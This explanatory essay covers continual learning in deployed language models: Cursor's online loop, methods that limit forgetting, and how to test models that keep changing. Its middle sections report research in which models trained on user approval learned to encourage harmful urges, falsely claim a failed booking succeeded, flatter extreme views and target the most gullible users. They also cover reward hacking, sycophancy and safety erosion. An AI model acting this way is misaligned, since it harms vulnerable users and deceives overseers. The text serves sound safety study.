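Cursor's loop shows that a released product can learn from use by updating its weights. The signal is so noisy, though, that each update needs a very large batch, so the model learns what programmers in general accept. One person's corrections would barely affect it, so the loop doesn't produce the colleague Dwarkesh Patel wanted. Cursor says it is exploring versions for particular organisations. A company needs many users to run such a loop, but it doesn't have to pre-train its own model. Composer 2.5 builds on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model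 to Its Agent*.

### Slower loops elsewhere

Cursor is unusually fast. AI Engineer's (2026) account of a conference talk places companies on a scale from one-off training, through daily batches, to a single system that learns from each request before it serves the next. Many businesses are still at the first stage, with records of past use but no working loop for learning from them. Greylock's *RL in Real Life* names Cognition, which also makes coding tools, as another early user of online reinforcement learning. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) proposes offering continual learning as a service, so companies wouldn't have to build their own systems.

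Chatbots made for conversation have gone through the cycle more slowly. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes seven versions of a chat model between January and July 2024, about one a month. In human comparisons with GPT-4o, the third version won 37.4% of the time and the seventh 46.2%. The developers also tested three versions on small groups of users to see whether better answers led people to use the product more. The results suggested that they did, although some were too uncertain to rule out no effect.

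*CARE* (2026) reports on a customer-service model that went through five rounds of improvement in production. Its evaluation avoids several common weaknesses. In seven regions, the final model and GPT-5.4, which had previously done the work, served different users during the same period, so a seasonal change in complaints would affect both. The evaluation also used the same 559 test cases for every version, and the system that scored the answers was separate from the one that found failures to train on. However, engineers also improved the software around the model between rounds, so a later version's better score may partly reflect their work.

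Frequent training needn't cost as much as it does now. Huang and colleagues calculate that 30% to 42% of online training time is spent repeating calculations that the computers already did when they answered the user. Their system saves some of those results and uses idle capacity on the same machines, which made training 1.26 to 1.72 times as fast with little effect on response times.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

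Reinforcement learning seems to cause much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on maths, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. They used each method with dozens of settings, then tested the models on unrelated tasks. With reinforcement learning, old abilities stayed nearly the same as performance on the new task improved. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task, but old abilities declined, most sharply when the new task was maths.

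The difference seems to depend on how far training moves the model's answers on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this distance with the KL divergence. In a small experiment with pictures of digits and clothes, it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method they used, while measures of weight change accounted for 34% to 58%. For the language models, the KL figure was 71%. Their measure averages over the old model's answers, whereas the penalty in RLHF averages over the new model's. The RLHF version did nearly as well in the small experiment, accounting for 93% of the variation.

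An invented example shows why reinforcement learning can move a model less than imitating written examples does. A model answers a question with X 60% of the time, Y 30% and Z 10%, and only Y and Z are correct. Reinforcement learning strengthens the correct answers that the model already gives. If the proportions between them stay the same, the model ends with Y at 75% and Z at 25%, a KL divergence of ln(1/0.4), or 0.92, from the starting model. Imitating written examples that always use Z also makes every answer correct, but the divergence is ln(1/0.1), or 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this kind of reinforcement learning reaches the fully correct policy closest to the starting model. It does this without an explicit KL penalty, and their experiments used none.

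They also tested whether the benefit comes from learning from mistakes. An algorithm that trained only on the model's own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, which also learns from wrong ones. SimPO, a relative of DPO that learns from stored pairs of good and bad answers, behaved like supervised fine-tuning. Training on the current model's own answers therefore matters most. On the digit task, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the researchers constructed examples as close as possible to the model's existing answers.

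This favours RLHF with fresh answers, and may be a drawback of DPO on stored ones. However, the models were rewarded for success at tasks with a definite outcome, so the result may not apply to training on human preferences. Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why a larger KL divergence damages old abilities, or whether the pattern holds in frontier models. Staying close to the old model is also unhelpful when its usual answer needs to change.

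### Other ways to limit forgetting

Reinforcement learning requires a reward, but sometimes a developer has only examples. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), another team that included Shenfeld used on-policy distillation with one model as both teacher and student. Only the teacher has a worked example in its prompt, and the student learns from its own answers without a reward. In tests centred on a 7-billion-parameter model, the method let one model learn several skills in turn without getting worse at the earlier ones. It may be harder to use in a product because, according to AI Engineer's *Scaling up Continual Learning* (2026), long tasks with many tool calls can make the training diverge, and the hints given to the teacher can leak into what the student learns.

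The same idea can move an agent's notes into its weights. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, first extract general lessons from records of the model's use, then train the model on its own answers until it has absorbed them. Users then get the updated model, which produces better records for the next round. All the training happens on the developer's servers, so the user's side only supplies the records. Prompts would no longer need to include the lessons, but lessons stored in the weights are harder to read or delete.

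Training on selected answers from earlier versions can work too. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on its own successful solutions to planning problems and repeated the process. By the fifth generation, its performance had more than doubled on all three kinds of problem tested. Early generations' solutions to simple problems helped later generations solve harder ones.

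Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, restrict which parameters can change. Their 1.3-billion-parameter model has a large table of memory slots and uses only a few of them for each token. Training changes only the slots that the new material uses much more than ordinary text does. After the model learned new facts, its score on a standard question-answering test fell by 11%, compared with 71% with LoRA and 89% when they trained the whole network. LoRA also changes few parameters, so its result suggests that doing this doesn't by itself prevent forgetting.

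*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a model writes its own training data. After reading a passage, the model writes out implications of the text and trains on them. Reinforcement learning rewards it for writing the kinds of implications that lead to better answers later. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way correctly answered 47.0% of questions about passages it could no longer see, compared with 33.5% when it trained on the passages alone. However, it got worse at answering questions about earlier passages as it learned new ones.

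All of these experiments used models much smaller than those behind the leading chatbots, and most involved only a few updates. Cursor's loop has run at a far larger scale, but its published results measure what users did with the code and don't cover forgetting.

### Learning to manipulate the users who allow it

Training directly on users' approval carries a risk that paid labelling mostly avoids. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that had already been through safety training, on feedback from simulated users. Other language models played the users and rated the answers. After each round, the researchers trained the model on its best-rated and worst-rated conversations, then repeated the process with the new version. They used four settings:

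- **Therapy.** Users with a harmful urge, such as taking drugs, gave high ratings to answers that supported it. The model learned to encourage them.
- **Booking.** The booking tool failed, but users couldn't see the error. The model learned to say that it had booked the ticket, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.
- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and gave better ratings later if they did. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
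- **Politics.** Users wanted agreement. The model learned to agree with even extreme opinions.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. They also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Not everyone who talks to a chatbot about drugs wants encouragement, so in a further experiment in the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful answers. The descriptions of these users suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise them and encourage their urges, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. This happened even when the descriptions didn't say that the users were gullible.

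An example with invented numbers shows why a small minority is enough. Suppose the 98% approve of sensible advice 80% of the time and harmful encouragement 10% of the time, while the 2% approve of sensible advice 30% of the time and harmful encouragement 90% of the time.

| What the model does | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sensible advice | 79.0% |
| Encourages everyone | 11.6% |
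| Encourages only the 2% | 80.2% |

The targeted policy has the highest approval, so training favours it. In a test comparing versions on real users, it would look like a modest improvement.

Williams and colleagues tried two fixes. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total, barely reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. Using GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training helped in several cases, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting, and the model could still learn harmful habits from borderline conversations that got through. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about the ticket, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

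Standard tests were poor at revealing the problem. The trained models often scored no worse for sycophancy or toxicity than before training, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the difference in scores disappeared. Adding safety data improved the scores but did not make the models' behaviour in therapy conversations much safer. When a model could reason in a hidden scratchpad, it usually justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

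This evidence is limited because no real person took part and the simulated ratings were designed to reward bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues admit that the advice setting is unrealistic, but argue that this matters less given the 2% result, since the problem can arise even if a developer has only a few such users. They also cite concurrent work by Wen and colleagues, who found that RLHF could lead models to mislead real human judges about whether an answer was correct. Ordinary RLHF is safer in one respect, because the model usually knows nothing about the labeller who will judge it and so can't adapt to that person's weaknesses.

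There has been more reason to worry about training on user feedback since 2024. GPT-4o's sycophantic update, which OpenAI partly blamed on its thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, showed that user approval can be a bad training target at scale. Composer's unnecessary questions show that training on live use can teach a model to exploit gaps in its reward. Neither case involved a model that singled out vulnerable users, but very few people would see such behaviour, whereas GPT-4o's flattery was noticeable because it reached so many.

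Developers still have reason to listen to users. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) examined answers that a model had failed to fix by itself but had fixed after seeing the user's comment. When the researchers gave the failed version and the comment back to the model, an AI judge preferred the result. They chose only cases in which the comment had already proved useful, so the finding is little evidence of how often comments help. But a comment that explains what went wrong gives a developer much more to check than a thumbs-down does.

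### How later training wears away safety

Training a model on new tasks can make it forget its safety behaviour, even if nobody rewards harmful behaviour. Hou and colleagues cite tests with the TRACE benchmark, in which training aligned models on a sequence of new tasks eroded their general ability, their ability to follow instructions and their safety behaviour. A developer who trains a model further on tax law may not think to check whether it still refuses to help with a weapon.

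Safety training can also damage other abilities, and Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, have a remedy for that side of the problem. They use small sets of general data, for example on truthfulness, to find directions in which changing the weights would affect general ability. They then remove the part of each safety update that lies along those directions:

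new update = g − U(Uᵀg)

where g is the original update and the columns of U are the protected directions. If g is (3, 4) and the first coordinate is protected, the new update is (0, 4). The model still learns about safety, but only through changes that should leave the protected abilities alone. The developer has to recalculate the directions as training goes on, because they shift with the weights.

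Sun and colleagues tested this on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The average gain over ten tests of safety and general ability rose from 34.0% to 42.7% for one model and from 19.7% to 33.0% for the other. The method protects only what the reference data covers, and its mathematics is exact only for very small steps.

To protect safety from later training, a developer would need to reverse the method by finding the directions that matter for safety and removing them from updates on other subjects. The same formula would apply, but Sun and colleagues' results don't show that this works. Safety may be harder to protect because a small reference set could easily omit the kind of harmful request that matters later.

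### When a model learns from its own answers

A developer who wants constant updates may prefer training that needs no human labels. Consistency training rewards a model for giving consistent answers, for example across several attempts at a question or several phrasings of it. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven such methods on 108 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They first gave each model a specific fault, then measured whether consistency training reduced or worsened that fault.

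| Fault | Share of runs in which it decreased | Average change with the strongest method, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 |
| Broad misbehaviour learned from narrow bad data | 72% | −17.2 |
| Reliance on misleading cues | 50% | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 |

The last column shows results for a method that makes a model's internal activity similar whether or not a prompt contains a misleading cue.

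Africa and Mani suggest that the outcome depends on how uniform the bad behaviour is. Their reward-hacking models cheated in many different ways, so the cheating tended to disappear when training favoured agreement. The sycophantic models nearly always followed the same pattern of validation and praise, which training could easily reinforce. In a control experiment, models trained on their own answers without selection or scoring did not become more sycophantic on average, so choosing which answers to keep seems to cause that part of the harm.

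Earlier RLHF gave some protection against sycophancy but made little difference to the other faults. Consistency training increased sycophancy by 19.8 points in the pre-trained versions of Llama 3.1 and had almost no effect on the post-trained versions. Scores on a test of harmful compliance rose from an average of 0.003 before consistency training to 0.113 afterwards, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. The researchers had deliberately created the faults, and a model that starts out well behaved may become more reliably so. But a developer who doesn't know about a fault can't tell whether consistency training will reinforce good behaviour or bad, so Africa and Mani recommend testing for harmful behaviour after the training as well as before it.

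### Testing a model that keeps changing

A safety test applies only to the version tested. If Cursor released a Composer version every five hours all year, it would release about 1,750. If an outside auditor spent a month studying one of them, Cursor would have released more than 140 newer versions by the time the auditor reported. OpenAI has proposed that several senior managers should review a safety case before a training run continues, which would be hard to fit into a five-hour cycle.

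Developers can run automatic tests before each release, as Cursor already does. But small losses can accumulate if a developer only compares each version with the one before. A decline of 0.1 percentage points on a safety test would be too small to distinguish from noise. After 100 such declines, which would take three weeks at Cursor's pace, the score would be 10 points lower. Comparing each version with a fixed baseline, as *CARE* did with its 559 cases, would reveal the trend. The developer has to keep the test cases out of the training data and add new ones as new kinds of failure appear.

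AI Engineer (2026) points out in another article that training fewer parameters, as LoRA does, doesn't show that nothing has got worse. It also notes that developers have to turn records of use into tasks they can rerun and score before using them for testing.

Even a good fixed test may miss behaviour that appears only with certain users. Williams and colleagues think a developer would have to inspect the model's outputs on the kinds of conversation it was trained on. Normally only the developer has those conversations, so outsiders can't repeat the check. Separate versions for each organisation or user would make testing harder, because there would be many more models and less data about each.

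Developers can make the problem more manageable by updating daily or weekly, which leaves time for longer tests and for a person to approve the result. This also slows learning, and if developers try to catch up by taking several training steps on one batch, they will be using answers from an outdated version of the model. Jackson and colleagues warn that this makes training harder and increases the chance of over-optimisation. Developers can also give a new version to a small share of users first, although a harm that affects 2% of users may be too rare to notice in a small group.

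If a problem gets through, the developer can roll back to an earlier version. This is quick if the company has kept the old weights, but it discards whatever the model has learned since. It doesn't undo the effects of bad advice that users have already followed. The faulty version may also have written answers that are now in the training data, as happened with the OpenAI models that kept mentioning goblins, so the developer has to find and remove those.

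Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* predicts that businesses will adopt memory and revised instructions well before they routinely let deployed models change their weights. People can read a note, approve it and delete it if it is wrong. Before allowing routine weight changes, a company would need good answers on privacy, poisoned data, forgetting, testing, record-keeping and rollback. A coding company can accept more risk than a mental-health service, because people using a coding tool can usually run the program to see whether it works.
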